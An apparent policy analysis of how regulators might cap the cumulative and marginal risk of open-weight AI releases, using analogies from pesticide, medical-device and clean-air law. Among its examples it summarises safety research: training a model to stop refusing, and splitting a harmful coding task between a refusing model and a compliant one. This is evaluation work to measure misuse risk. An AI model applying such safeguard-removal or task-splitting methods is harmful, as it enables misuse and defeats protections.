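AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The formula should instead use how much sooner the release makes those abilities available without safeguards. If GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four months but another developer would have published an equally capable open model six weeks after it, that period is six weeks. A developer can only guess at this number and has an interest in guessing low. If the rival has not yet decided to publish, the developer should assume a longer period. The time the release saves attackers may also be unusually harmful,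 since defenders have had less time to prepare.

### Risk models built from expert estimates

Analysts lack data on most of the chain, so they have to ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this as a starting point, noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

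Murray and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI and several other organisations, built detailed models of this kind for cybercrime. They cover nine types of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each type, the expected yearly damage is:

*attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world with little or no use of AI. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each quantity would change if AI could solve particular benchmark tasks. Each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a confidence level. The experts discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers then drew thousands of random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible damage. For the other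 eight scenarios, they used an AI model to play the part of five different experts.

According to these estimates, the AI of late 2025 had increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent decreases in the other two came partly from the simulated experts' overconfidence. They gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the rare, very costly attacks that had raised the average. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

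Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they hope that publishing the figures will let experts find out exactly where they disagree. Their estimates also became less certain as the assumed capability rose, which makes it harder to set thresholds for the most capable models, where they are needed most.

A regulator can allow for this by considering the average of the possible figures as well as the most likely one. Suppose the limit on the damage a release adds is £20 million a year. Analysts think there is a 70% chance that a release would add £5 million a year, a 20% chance of £20 million and a 10% chance of £200 million. The most likely figure is a quarter of the limit, but the average, weighted by probability, is £27.5 million, which is over the limit.

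A stricter rule would require the damage to stay below the limit with 95% probability. The more uncertain the estimate, the further below the limit the best guess would have to be. If the 95th percentile is thirty times the best guess, for example, the best guess can be at most a thirtieth of the limit. Toxicologists do something similar with the *margin of exposure*, which is the dose that causes a measurable effect in animals divided by the dose people receive. Idahosa-Taylor explains that they regard a margin above 10,000 as a low concern, partly to allow for uncertainty, without claiming to know the risk at the dose people receive.

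Analysts should apply such a margin once, to the final result. If they chose a value with only a 5% chance of being too low for each of the four quantities and multiplied them, the chance that all four were too low would be about 1 in 160,000, assuming independent errors, and almost no release would pass. A single margin on the total is demanding enough. It also gives developers a reason to gather better evidence, because a developer that runs a larger trial can narrow the range and so qualify to publish a more capable model.

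## Adding up many small risks

If a regulator exempts every source of risk below a certain level, the total risk depends on how many sources there are. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of drinking water. If the water contained 300 chemicals, each with a seemingly trivial cancer risk of 1 in 10 million a year, someone who drank it for 70 years would have about a 1 in 500 chance of getting cancer from it.

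*An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (Mumpower, 1986) concluded that exempting trivial risks usually does good or at least no harm, but that the actual exemption level can end up far from the nominal one. Regulators should therefore judge such a policy by all the risks it would let accumulate over time, even if each exemption looks reasonable by itself.

Agencies may not see the total risk because they divide up the work. At Whipple's 1985 workshop, Menkes and Frey pointed out that an agency often cannot consider risks outside its own field and tends to treat them as someone else's problem. Exemptions from several agencies can then each expose the same person to a small risk without any agency adding up the risks.

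Limits on individual risk make this worse. Adler criticises them for ignoring how many people face the risk, and wants regulators to use population risk or a similar measure. He also finds it unclear which cutoffs are justified. He objects, too, that regulators treat a person's risk as a frequency, like the share of benzene workers who develop leukaemia, when they should ask how likely the harm is given all the evidence. Judging likelihood from all the evidence suits open weights, since nobody has a record of model-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a frequency.

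Whipple suggested lowering the limit as the exposed population grows, from 1 in 100,000 a year for fewer than 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million for the whole United States. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because one source that exposed all 230 million Americans at the strictest limit would still cause 23 deaths a year, and a hundred such sources would cause 2,300.

Regulators can also make each limit stricter when they expect many sources. According to the National Academies chapter, proposed cutoffs for radiation are usually higher than those for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation. Whipple describes a British proposal to exempt only 1 microsievert a year, a hundredth of the dose it treated as trivial, because people may be exposed to several sources. The IAEA's 10 microsieverts includes a smaller allowance for the same reason. To do the same for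 open weights, a regulator would have to guess how many models developers will publish.

### Twenty releases at 0.1% each

Suppose that twenty open-weight models are public at the same time. Each adds a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, and each does so in a different way, so that no model affects the danger from the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

*1 − 0.999²⁰ = 1.98%*

If twenty released models each add a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster a year, together they add about 2% a year. If all twenty remained equally dangerous for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 18%, although each developer could truthfully say that its own release added only 1 in 1,000 a year. To keep the total at 0.1% a year, a regulator would have to limit each release to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

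### When simple addition is wrong

In practice, releasing one model often changes how much risk another adds. The table shows three invented pairs of models. In each pair, either model would add a risk of 0.1% a year if it were the only one public.

| How the two models relate | Added by the second release | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable, with the same attackers | almost nothing | about 0.1% |
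| Separate dangers | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Complementary skills | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Attackers who need only one capable model gain little from a second, as in the hospital example. If this were true of all twenty releases, together they would add little more than 0.1%, and the estimate of 2% would be far too high. Keeping any one of the twenty private would also reduce the risk very little.

Adding up the risks of individual models underestimates the total when the models have complementary strengths. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested the effect of splitting a task between two models, using 300 requests for code with a deliberate security flaw. It paired a strong hosted model, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker open model, which usually complied but often lacked the skill. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Neither exceeded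 about 3% alone, even when the task was split into parts and one model did them all, so the gain came from combining the models. The strong model never had to produce anything harmful.

The effect varied from pair to pair. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and at best 31% with a strong model's help. The models are now old, and another AI model judged the results, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the jump from 3% to 43%.

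A developer that tests only its own model cannot detect this kind of danger, which may not exist until someone else releases a complementary model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use. If the weights have been published, however, a bad result would come too late to withdraw them.

Models can also fail together. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that different models share failures, and that the damage grows when people deploy the models side by side. Suppose that twenty hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance that their AI system fails. If the failures are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one, but practically no chance that all twenty fail. If every hospital runs the same open weights with the same hidden flaw, the chance of any failure may be only 1%, but then all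 twenty fail at once and patients cannot go to another hospital. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases, so a regulator who added up expected failures would miss the difference.

Risk estimates can also share an error. If twenty developers rely on the same test and it misses a danger, all twenty estimates will be too low, and adding them up will not cancel the error.

Harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from bad medical advice, have to be added up differently. If chatbots' advice seriously harms one user in a million each year, 50 million users will suffer about 50 such harms, whether they all use one model or are spread across ten. A new release adds to this total if it attracts people who didn't use chatbots before or gives worse advice than the models its users switched from. A company can count the users of a model it hosts, but nobody can count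 everyone who runs downloaded weights.

### The risk cup

Pesticide regulators deal with multiple sources by keeping a shared account. Historically, as EPA's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* (2002) explains, they had looked at one chemical and one route of exposure at a time. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made the EPA consider two kinds of total before it decides how much residue to allow on food:

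- *Aggregate exposure* is all of one pesticide that a person takes in from food, drinking water and use around the home.
- *Cumulative effects* come from all the pesticides that harm the body in the same way, which the Act calls a "common mechanism of toxicity".

The EPA calls the safe total a "risk cup". Suppose the cup holds 100 units and a pesticide's residues on twenty crops contribute 5 units each. The cup is full, so the EPA cannot approve the pesticide for another crop unless it cuts back an existing use.

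Richard Fenske, an environmental health scientist, explains in NASD's *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup* (1999) that the EPA must reduce the permitted residues if the risk cup is too full, most simply by restricting the most toxic chemicals. In August 1999 the agency announced restrictions on two of them, methyl parathion and azinphos-methyl. Apple growers could still use azinphos-methyl, but only 9 pounds per acre instead of 12.

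### Adding up the organophosphates

Both chemicals are organophosphates, which block an enzyme that nerves need in both insects and people. Organophosphates were the first group the EPA identified as having a common mechanism. Some are thousands of times more potent than others, so the EPA needed a common unit before it could add up people's exposure to them.

The EPA chose methamidophos, one member of the family, as the standard. For each chemical, it estimated the daily dose that lowers the enzyme's activity in rats' brains by 10%, then compared that dose with the one for methamidophos. The doses in the table are for female rats and come from OECD's *Case Study on the Use of Integrated Approaches for Testing and Assessment* (2017). The human intakes are invented. All amounts are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

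| Pesticide | Dose with a 10% effect | Potency compared with methamidophos | Invented intake | Equivalent in methamidophos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamidophos | 0.08 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Dicrotophos | 0.04 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Chlorpyrifos | 1.48 | about 1/19 | 0.0037 | 0.0002 |
| Malathion | 314 | about 1/3,900 | 0.79 | 0.0002 |

The total is equivalent to 0.0008 milligrams of methamidophos. Dividing 0.08 by 0.0008 gives a margin of exposure of 100, exactly the EPA's target. Each pesticide alone would have a comfortable margin of 400. A fifth pesticide with the same contribution would reduce the combined margin to 80, below the target.

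The real calculation, in EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006), combined measured residues in food, the diets of more than 20,000 people, models of drinking water in seven regions, and use of the pesticides in and around homes. EPA multiplied its potency estimates for many of the chemicals by up to ten to protect children. It then averaged each person's exposure over 21 days and focused on the 99.9th percentile, the level that only one person in 1,000 would exceed.

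Nearly every group had a margin of at least 100. Children aged three to five had a margin of 99, which the EPA reasonably treated as no different from 100. Young children in southern Florida had a margin of 61, although another passage of the assessment gives a figure near 80. The cause of this lower margin was phorate, an insecticide that might run off sugarcane fields into drinking water for about 16 days a year.

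The EPA still concluded that the Florida children were safe. It thought its estimate for phorate was much too high, partly because its model assumed that farmers treated all the sugarcane on the same day. It also expected chlorine at the water works to destroy most of the chemical within a day, and it required monitoring of the water to check. It called the 99.9th percentile a "rule of thumb" and noted that the Florida children reached the target margin between the 99.5th and 99.75th percentiles.

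These reasons are plausible, and the EPA had already ended many household uses of organophosphates. But the agency examined its own caution most closely when a group failed. If it had looked as hard for reasons the other estimates might be too low, some of those might have failed too. Watnick (1999), in *Risk Assessment*, had earlier accused the agency of applying the Act's protections for children too loosely, and argued that calculations of this kind present political choices as science.

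In *The Consequences of Consensus*, Cross makes the opposite complaint, that pesticide residues were already overregulated and the Act might make this worse. He cites a National Academy of Sciences warning that the Delaney Clause could force the EPA to ban a weak carcinogen while a stronger one stayed in use. A full risk cup could similarly keep out a new pesticide that is safer than the old ones, unless the EPA removes an old one to make room.

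The risk cup also leaves out part of the total risk. The EPA has assessed five groups of pesticides with common mechanisms, but it assesses each group separately, so someone could be close to the limit for all five at once.

### A shared allowance for model weights

Organophosphates can share a unit because they block the same enzyme, and the EPA gives each one a potency that does not depend on which others are present. A model's contribution to risk depends on what else is public, so a regulator could not assign it a permanent potency. The regulator would have to express the allowance as an outcome, such as an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone deliberately causes an epidemic. Cyberattacks and other harms would need their own allowances. To avoid the gap in the EPA's system, the regulator could also convert all these harms into expected deaths or economic damage and limit the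 total.

It could then assign each release the risk that release adds to everything already public. These amounts would add up to the correct total, even for complementary models. In the table of pairs, for example, the first model's 0.1% and the second model's 0.4% make 0.5%. But this method would create strange incentives. The developer of the first dangerous model might use up the whole allowance, after which others could publish equivalent models and be assigned almost no risk, so each developer would want someone else to go first. The developer of a complementary model would be assigned nearly all of a danger that depends just as much on the earlier model.

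A fairer method would average each model's contribution over every possible order of release, which would assign 0.25% to each of the two complementary developers. But the first developer's figure would rise from 0.1% to 0.25% after it had released its model, when it could no longer change its decision.

Pesticide law gives little guidance on how to divide an allowance. Under an EPA decision chart, officials are to reduce the risk from "any/all" chemicals in a group that fails, but the chart doesn't specify which manufacturers should reduce their share of the risk. The EPA does review related pesticides together, partly to treat them equally. Gaylor and Chen (1997), in *Strategy for Cost-Effective Reduction of the Sum of Health Risk Estimates*, suggest using the available money to reduce the combined risk of a mixture as far as possible. Similar reasoning for open weights would favour the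 releases that do the most good per unit of risk. Giving every company an equal share would be simpler, but a company could then get a larger share by splitting in two.

The EPA can cancel an old pesticide to make room for a new one, but a published model takes up part of the risk allowance for as long as people can use it to do harm. If a model estimated to use half the allowance turned out to be three times as dangerous, it would exceed the whole allowance by itself, and only better defences could bring the risk back down. A regulator would therefore have to hold much of the allowance in reserve.

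Dividing the allowance among countries would be harder, because each release exposes all of them. If ten governments each let their developers add a separate 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, everyone in the world would face a chance of about 1 in 100. Each government could ignore the other nine shares, like the agencies that worried Menkes and Frey. Dividing the allowance by population would give India far more than the United States, while dividing it by the number of capable developers would give most of it to the United States and China and none to most other countries.

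The EPA can keep its account because companies must supply it with data to get approval to sell a pesticide in the United States. A similar account for open weights would need an organisation that could examine models before release, test them in combination with public ones, and refuse permission to release them. No organisation has these powers, and one that did would also need the US and Chinese governments to accept its decisions.

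A less ambitious approach than estimating each model's share of the risk would be for a public institute to regularly measure what people can do with all the public models at once, compared with people who have none. The Massachusetts laboratory trial did something similar with hosted models from three companies. If the participants knew how to combine models, such a test would reflect both substitution and complementarity, and nobody would have to add up separate risks. The institute could publish the result for each kind of harm even if it had no power to stop a release. A government could then refuse a release that would probably push the total over its limit, but only if the developer was within its jurisdiction.

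## How the accepted level of risk can rise with each release

A limit on marginal risk can let total risk keep rising even if attackers gain nothing from having several models at once. Suppose attackers always use the most dangerous public model, and a regulator lets each new model be slightly more dangerous than that one. Once a developer publishes such a model, it becomes the baseline for the next release.

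### Thirty steps of 5%

The rule can be written as a recursion:

*Rₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + s) × Rₙ*

Here Rₙ is the yearly chance of disaster after n releases, and s is the largest proportional increase the regulator allows per release. If every developer uses the full allowance, Rₙ is the starting risk multiplied by (1 + s)ⁿ. The table uses an allowance of 5% and a starting risk of 1 in 1,000.

| Releases | Yearly chance of disaster | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
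|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.63 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 2.65 in 1,000 | 5% | 165% |
| 30 | 4.32 in 1,000 | 5% | 332% |

Each of the thirty releases follows the rule, but together they multiply the risk by about 4.3. The risk doubles roughly every 14 releases, and the rule sets no limit on the total. Releasing a safer model later doesn't lower the risk, because the most dangerous model is still available.

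The 5% figure is invented, but the concern is common. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial total even if each release seems acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

Testing each model only against the last one would not reveal the gradual rise in risk. If a tenth of novices complete a harmful task with the worst public model, one step raises their success rate to 10.5%. Detecting that change would take about 58,000 people per group, by the formula for trial sizes given earlier. Thirty steps raise the rate to about 43%, which a trial with 24 people per group could detect by comparing the latest model with the original baseline. A regulator who compares each release only with its predecessor could therefore miss this increase, finding no significant difference thirty times in a row.

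### Smaller steps and more developers

David Krueger, who objects to marginal risk on moral grounds, also makes the practical point that a developer can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Under the 5% rule, a regulator would refuse a model that was 20% more dangerous than the worst public one, but the developer could reach the same level with four releases, each about 4.7% more dangerous than the one before.

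Krueger also argues that the risk rises faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. One company at the same pace would raise it by 13% in that time. This assumes that the companies build on one another's releases. If all ten published similar models on the same day, and attackers needed only one, the risk would rise by 1% that month.

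Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparison with competitors could erode safety standards, even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", the least responsible company sets the baseline and the others quickly weaken their safeguards to keep up. If one company ignored the 5% rule and released a model twice as dangerous as any other, the next company could lawfully go to 2.1 times the old level. In the "boiling frog" case, every company follows the rules, but several each make a small and apparently justified change, and the total risk rises too slowly for anyone to notice.

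A race to the bottom and a boiling frog need different remedies. A regulator could respond to a race to the bottom by excluding the defector's model from the baseline, but this would not help with the boiling frog problem, in which every company has followed the rule.

Companies have some reasons to resist lowering their safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that doing so could reduce public trust in them, although a gradual decline might provoke less of a backlash than a sudden one. A company would also struggle to convince a court that a harm was unforeseeable if it had once guarded against that risk and then dropped the safeguard because a rival had none.

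Setting s to zero, so that a new model may be no more dangerous than the most dangerous public one, would stop the accepted risk from rising if the tests were perfect. But some slightly more dangerous models will pass by mistake, and each one will raise the baseline for later releases. American regulation of medical devices shows how far standards can drift under this kind of rule.

### Devices approved by comparison with older devices

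Before 1976, American companies could generally sell medical devices without prior FDA review. Congress then introduced reviews, but let many new devices avoid the full process if they were "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that in 1990 Congress also let companies use as predicates devices that had themselves been cleared by comparison. If the new device uses significantly different technology, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions.

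The FDA has rarely found that a device fails this test. According to the Institute of Medicine, it found equivalence in about 99.5% of its decisions on devices with new technology in fiscal years 2005 to 2007.

The resulting chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes (implants that support weak tissue) that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Its immediate predicates had entered the market only four and a half years earlier on average, so the baseline for comparison kept changing. 97% of the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when nobody had to prove that a mesh was safe. Of the 74 new meshes with a known ancestry, 12 descended from meshes that had been recalled for serious flaws in their design or materials,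 though descent alone does not prove that the new meshes shared those flaws.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes "predicate creep" as many small differences that add up to a very different device. It traces a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through a network of 50 devices, including hand-held forceps and probes for freezing tissue.

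The best-known failure is the ASR XL, an artificial hip from DePuy with a metal ball that moves against a metal socket. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, explains that the FDA cleared the hip in 2008 without a clinical trial. Three of its features each resembled an earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, found 95 devices in its ancestry. The chain went back to three hips from before 1976, which manufacturers had abandoned long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

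The new hip had the same problem, and DePuy recalled it. The rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times that for traditional ones, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). When Australian researchers compared the ASR with all conventional hips, instead of with the earlier hips it was based on, its high failure rate was evident after nine months. By then surgeons had implanted it in many patients, and removing it required another operation.

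The Institute of Medicine concluded that the clearance process could not become a test of safety while devices only had to be equivalent to any earlier device, and it recommended replacing the process. But it found no public-health crisis, and later evidence also suggests that most chains of comparisons end without harm. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates that 12.6% of devices cleared by comparison are recalled within nine years, against 32.0% of those that went through full approval. Full approval is for the riskiest products, which makes the cleared devices look safer by contrast.

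Risk is likely to rise more consistently across releases of open-weight models than across versions of a device. A change to a mesh may make it safer or more dangerous, so many of the changes cancel out. AI developers nearly always try to make the next model more capable, which usually increases the risk of misuse.

### Standards that tighten over time

A moving baseline can also make a rule stricter. The FDA's "no residue" test for meat once depended on the best available chemistry, so every better instrument tightened it. The European railway principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art can have the same effect. If each new system is 5% safer than the last, thirty generations reduce the risk to about a fifth of its original level. The risk falls only because railways retire their old systems, which nobody can do with published weights.

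In 2018 the FDA hoped to tighten device comparisons in this way by steering companies towards newer predicates. It later decided that age was a poor guide. Its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that a newer device may be better protected against hacking, but an older implant may have years of evidence that it is safe.

A regulator could set a standard for open weights that tightens over time by comparing safeguards instead of risks. If one developer showed that it could filter virology out of its training data at a reasonable cost, others would have to do the same. This rule would improve practice across the industry, but it could not replace a limit on risk, because even the best available safeguard might be too weak for a very dangerous model.

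### A fixed baseline for clean air

American law on air pollution has a working remedy for the ratchet. The national limits protect health, but in the 1970s much of the country had air far cleaner than they required. If regulators had checked new factories only against those limits, each could have made the air a little dirtier until every region barely complied. In 1977 Congress therefore added a programme called *prevention of significant deterioration*. In outline, it works as follows:

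1. Regulators fix a baseline, which is the concentration of a pollutant in an area when the first large new plant there applies for a permit.
2. They add an *increment*, the most by which all later growth together may raise that concentration. For nitrogen dioxide, the increment is 25 micrograms per cubic metre in most of the country and 2.5 in large national parks and wilderness areas.
3. Each applicant must show that its plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of the increment or of the national health limit, which is 100 micrograms for nitrogen dioxide.

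Suppose the baseline in an ordinary area is 30 micrograms. The ceiling is then 55, although the health limit is 100. If earlier plants have already added 20 micrograms, the next one can add at most 5, and splitting the project into five smaller plants would not raise that limit. The baseline stays at 30 no matter how many plants open. If an old plant closes or cuts its emissions, some of the 25-microgram increment becomes available again.

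The programme also requires each large new plant to use the best available control technology. This requirement tightens as technology improves, while the increment stays fixed. Regulators mostly use models of companies' emissions to calculate how much of an increment the companies have used, so these figures are only as accurate as the models.

In 2010 the EPA nearly reopened the gap with a rule on fine particles that exempted small contributions. A plant would pass automatically if its own effect was below a "significant impact level", regardless of how much other plants added. In most areas this level was 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre as a yearly average, and the increment was 4. Fourteen plants that each added 0.29 micrograms in the same place would all have been exempt, although together they would have added 4.06 and exceeded the increment.

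The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. The EPA conceded that its rule wrongly kept permit officials from asking for a full analysis where the air was already close to a limit. In January 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the automatic exemption in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, but did not decide whether the EPA could ever exempt small contributions. The court also struck down a related exemption from monitoring the air before construction, because Congress had required the monitoring.

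The EPA brought the idea back in 2018 as nonbinding guidance. Officials may still treat a very small contribution as insignificant and skip the full analysis, but this is no longer automatic, and they have to justify it for each permit. The Sierra Club sued again, and in 2020 the same court dismissed the case because the guidance was not a final decision it could review.

### Four remedies for model weights

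The table applies four possible remedies to the earlier example, in which developers want to publish one model a month for thirty months. Each model is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public, and the starting risk is 1 in 1,000.

| Remedy | Highest risk after thirty months |
|---|---|
| Keep the 5% limit but fix the baseline at the starting date | 1.05 in 1,000 |
| Cap the total increase at 1 in 1,000 | 1.98 in 1,000 |
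| Limit the increase to 10% a year for all developers together | about 1.3 in 1,000, and still rising |
| Exclude irresponsible releases from the baseline | 4.3 in 1,000 |

*A fixed baseline date* turns the allowance for each release into a limit on the total risk added by all releases, so only the first model in the example passes. This suits a regulator who thinks the starting risk is already close to the most that people should bear. The 5% is a poor choice for the total if it was only a convenient figure for one release.

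*A cap on the total increase* requires the regulator to choose that total directly, as Congress did for clean air. The first fourteen models pass and the fifteenth fails. Developers would compete for room under the cap, which raises the problems of sharing an allowance described in the previous section, and they would have a reason to publish early, before others used it up. But Krueger's two practical objections don't apply to a cap, because taking smaller steps or adding developers doesn't create more room.

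Krueger suggests that a lone developer could be allowed to increase risk at *a limited rate*, but says he has not seen anyone propose this. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, or ten developers would get ten times the allowance. It would slow the rise in risk but not stop it, since an increase of 10% a year still multiplies the risk by 2.6 in ten years. The delay is useful if defenders can use it to prepare, but a rate limit works better alongside a cap than in place of one.

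*Excluding irresponsible releases* means a developer cannot cite a model whose own developer took too little care. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models within weeks of a similarly capable release, without presenting comparable evaluations. If every public model counted, such releases would help to justify the next one.

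Device law has a weak version of this exclusion. A company cannot use a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated, but it can use one that the manufacturer recalled voluntarily. In 2023 the FDA proposed nonbinding guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or recalls linked to their design. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists that guidance as "under construction".

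An exclusion for model weights would need an authority to decide which releases were irresponsible, because companies would find fault with a rival's model or overlook its flaws, whichever suited them. It also would not stop the accepted level of risk from rising with each release, because all thirty releases in the boiling frog example follow the rules.

### Releases that change nothing

The best argument against a fixed baseline or an exclusion is that either can forbid a release that has no effect on risk, as a baseline without AI can. For example, a regulator might cap total risk at 2 in 1,000, and a careless company outside its jurisdiction might then publish a model that raises the risk to 3 in 1,000. If a careful developer later wants to publish a model with the same abilities, size and cost, but with better documentation and support for hospitals, refusing permission would leave the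 risk at 3 in 1,000. The hospitals would either lose a useful model or use the first company's model instead.

Clean-air law offers a partial answer, since its test is whether a plant would cause or contribute to a breach of air-quality limits. A regulator of open weights could allow a release after someone had broken the risk cap, provided the release added no risk. But no test can show that a model adds no risk at all, so the regulator would have to accept some margin of error. If it compared each model with the latest one it had allowed, small increases in risk could again add up from one release to the next.

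It could avoid this by comparing every such release with the same reference model, in this case the one that broke the cap. With a 5% margin, thirty releases that are each compared with the one before can multiply the risk by 4.3. Comparing all thirty with one reference model would limit the total increase to 5%, as long as attackers need only one of them. The equivalent for artificial hips would be to compare every new design with one hip that has a good long-term record.

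If another company later released an even more dangerous model, the regulator could choose a new reference model. The accepted level of risk would then rise through a single public decision that people could challenge, rather than through dozens of technical judgements about similar models.

This exception would weaken the deterrent, because companies that expected to follow a reckless rival could welcome its release. A waiting period would reduce that temptation by limiting what a follower gains, but hospitals would also wait longer. How strict to be depends on whether refusals would influence other developers. A country that hosts most of the leading developers could reasonably refuse even some harmless releases to discourage a race. A small country with one developer that did the same would probably give up the benefits without changing anyone else's behaviour.

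### Whether defences can lower the risk again

Better defences can make published weights less useful to attackers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that much of the protection against misuse lies outside the model. For example, cybersecurity companies can fix weaknesses, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control the ingredients of weapons.

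In the example, a defence that halved every attacker's chance of success would cut the final risk from 4.3 in 1,000 to about 2.2, offsetting the increase from roughly fourteen releases. If developers kept publishing one slightly riskier model a month, the risk would return to its earlier level in about fourteen months. To hold the risk steady, defenders would have to reduce it by nearly 5% with every release.

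Defenders may succeed in some fields and not in others. A company that fixes a flaw in its software removes it for everyone who installs the update, and AI models can help find such flaws. Screening DNA orders protects less well if an attacker can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found little concrete evidence of how effective most such measures are against AI-related harms.

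A regulator would also have to decide who benefits when defences improve. Under clean-air law, a reduction in pollution can make room for new plants. If developers could always use the room that better defences create, the public would pay for DNA screening and vaccines while its risk stayed at the cap. The benefits of the extra models may make this worthwhile for the public, but developers should not automatically receive the whole gain. The regulator could, for instance, lower the cap by half of each improvement and make the other half available for releases.

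Only defences that already work should count. A government can promise a screening programme and never fund it, or end it after a few years. If developers had published more dangerous weights because of the programme, those weights would still be available after the screening stopped.

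## Four releases judged by their marginal risk

Between August 2025 and November 2026, four developers published weights and gave some account of how they handled the risk. No regulator had set a cap or a baseline for them. Their tests and stated reasons show roughly which threshold each applied.

### gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about the risk of weights that anyone can retrain. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b that an attacker could make. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

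They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges, mostly from security competitions.

OpenAI first compared the retrained gpt-oss with its own danger threshold, called High. It had already judged o3, one of its hosted models, to be below High in both biology and hacking, so a model weaker than o3 was probably below High too. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It did about as well as o3 on four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In hacking, it scored below o3 throughout. On five practice networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b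 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High.

The second comparison was with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On a new troubleshooting test, both the retrained and the ordinary gpt-oss were significantly better than all three. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model beat DeepSeek by about 3 to 5 points. But when OpenAI tested the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, as it had tested the other three, at least one open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

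Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but that the marginal risk was small. They had retrained their own model but not its rivals, so the measured gap is probably wider than the real one and overstates the marginal risk. Other weaknesses could have made the model look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried to put back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. All the tests measured capability, so they could not show how much the model would help a real person.

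OpenAI therefore applied two thresholds. The High level was the upper limit, and below it the company argued that the addition was close to trivial. Wallace and colleagues did not say how large a lead over other open models would have been too large, which matters because one test found a significant lead. They also warned that a series of releases could reach High without any clear jump. A fixed baseline is meant to prevent this drift.

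### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published Inkling and Inkling-Small in the summer of 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that neither was among the most capable models in the world, so the company mainly asked whether their weights would add materially to the risk from existing open models.

It tested the models in three ways. Its own staff ran tests on weapons, hacking, general misuse and harmful images and audio, some of them in 17 languages, and found results in line with other open models. Four outside organisations got early access:

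- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
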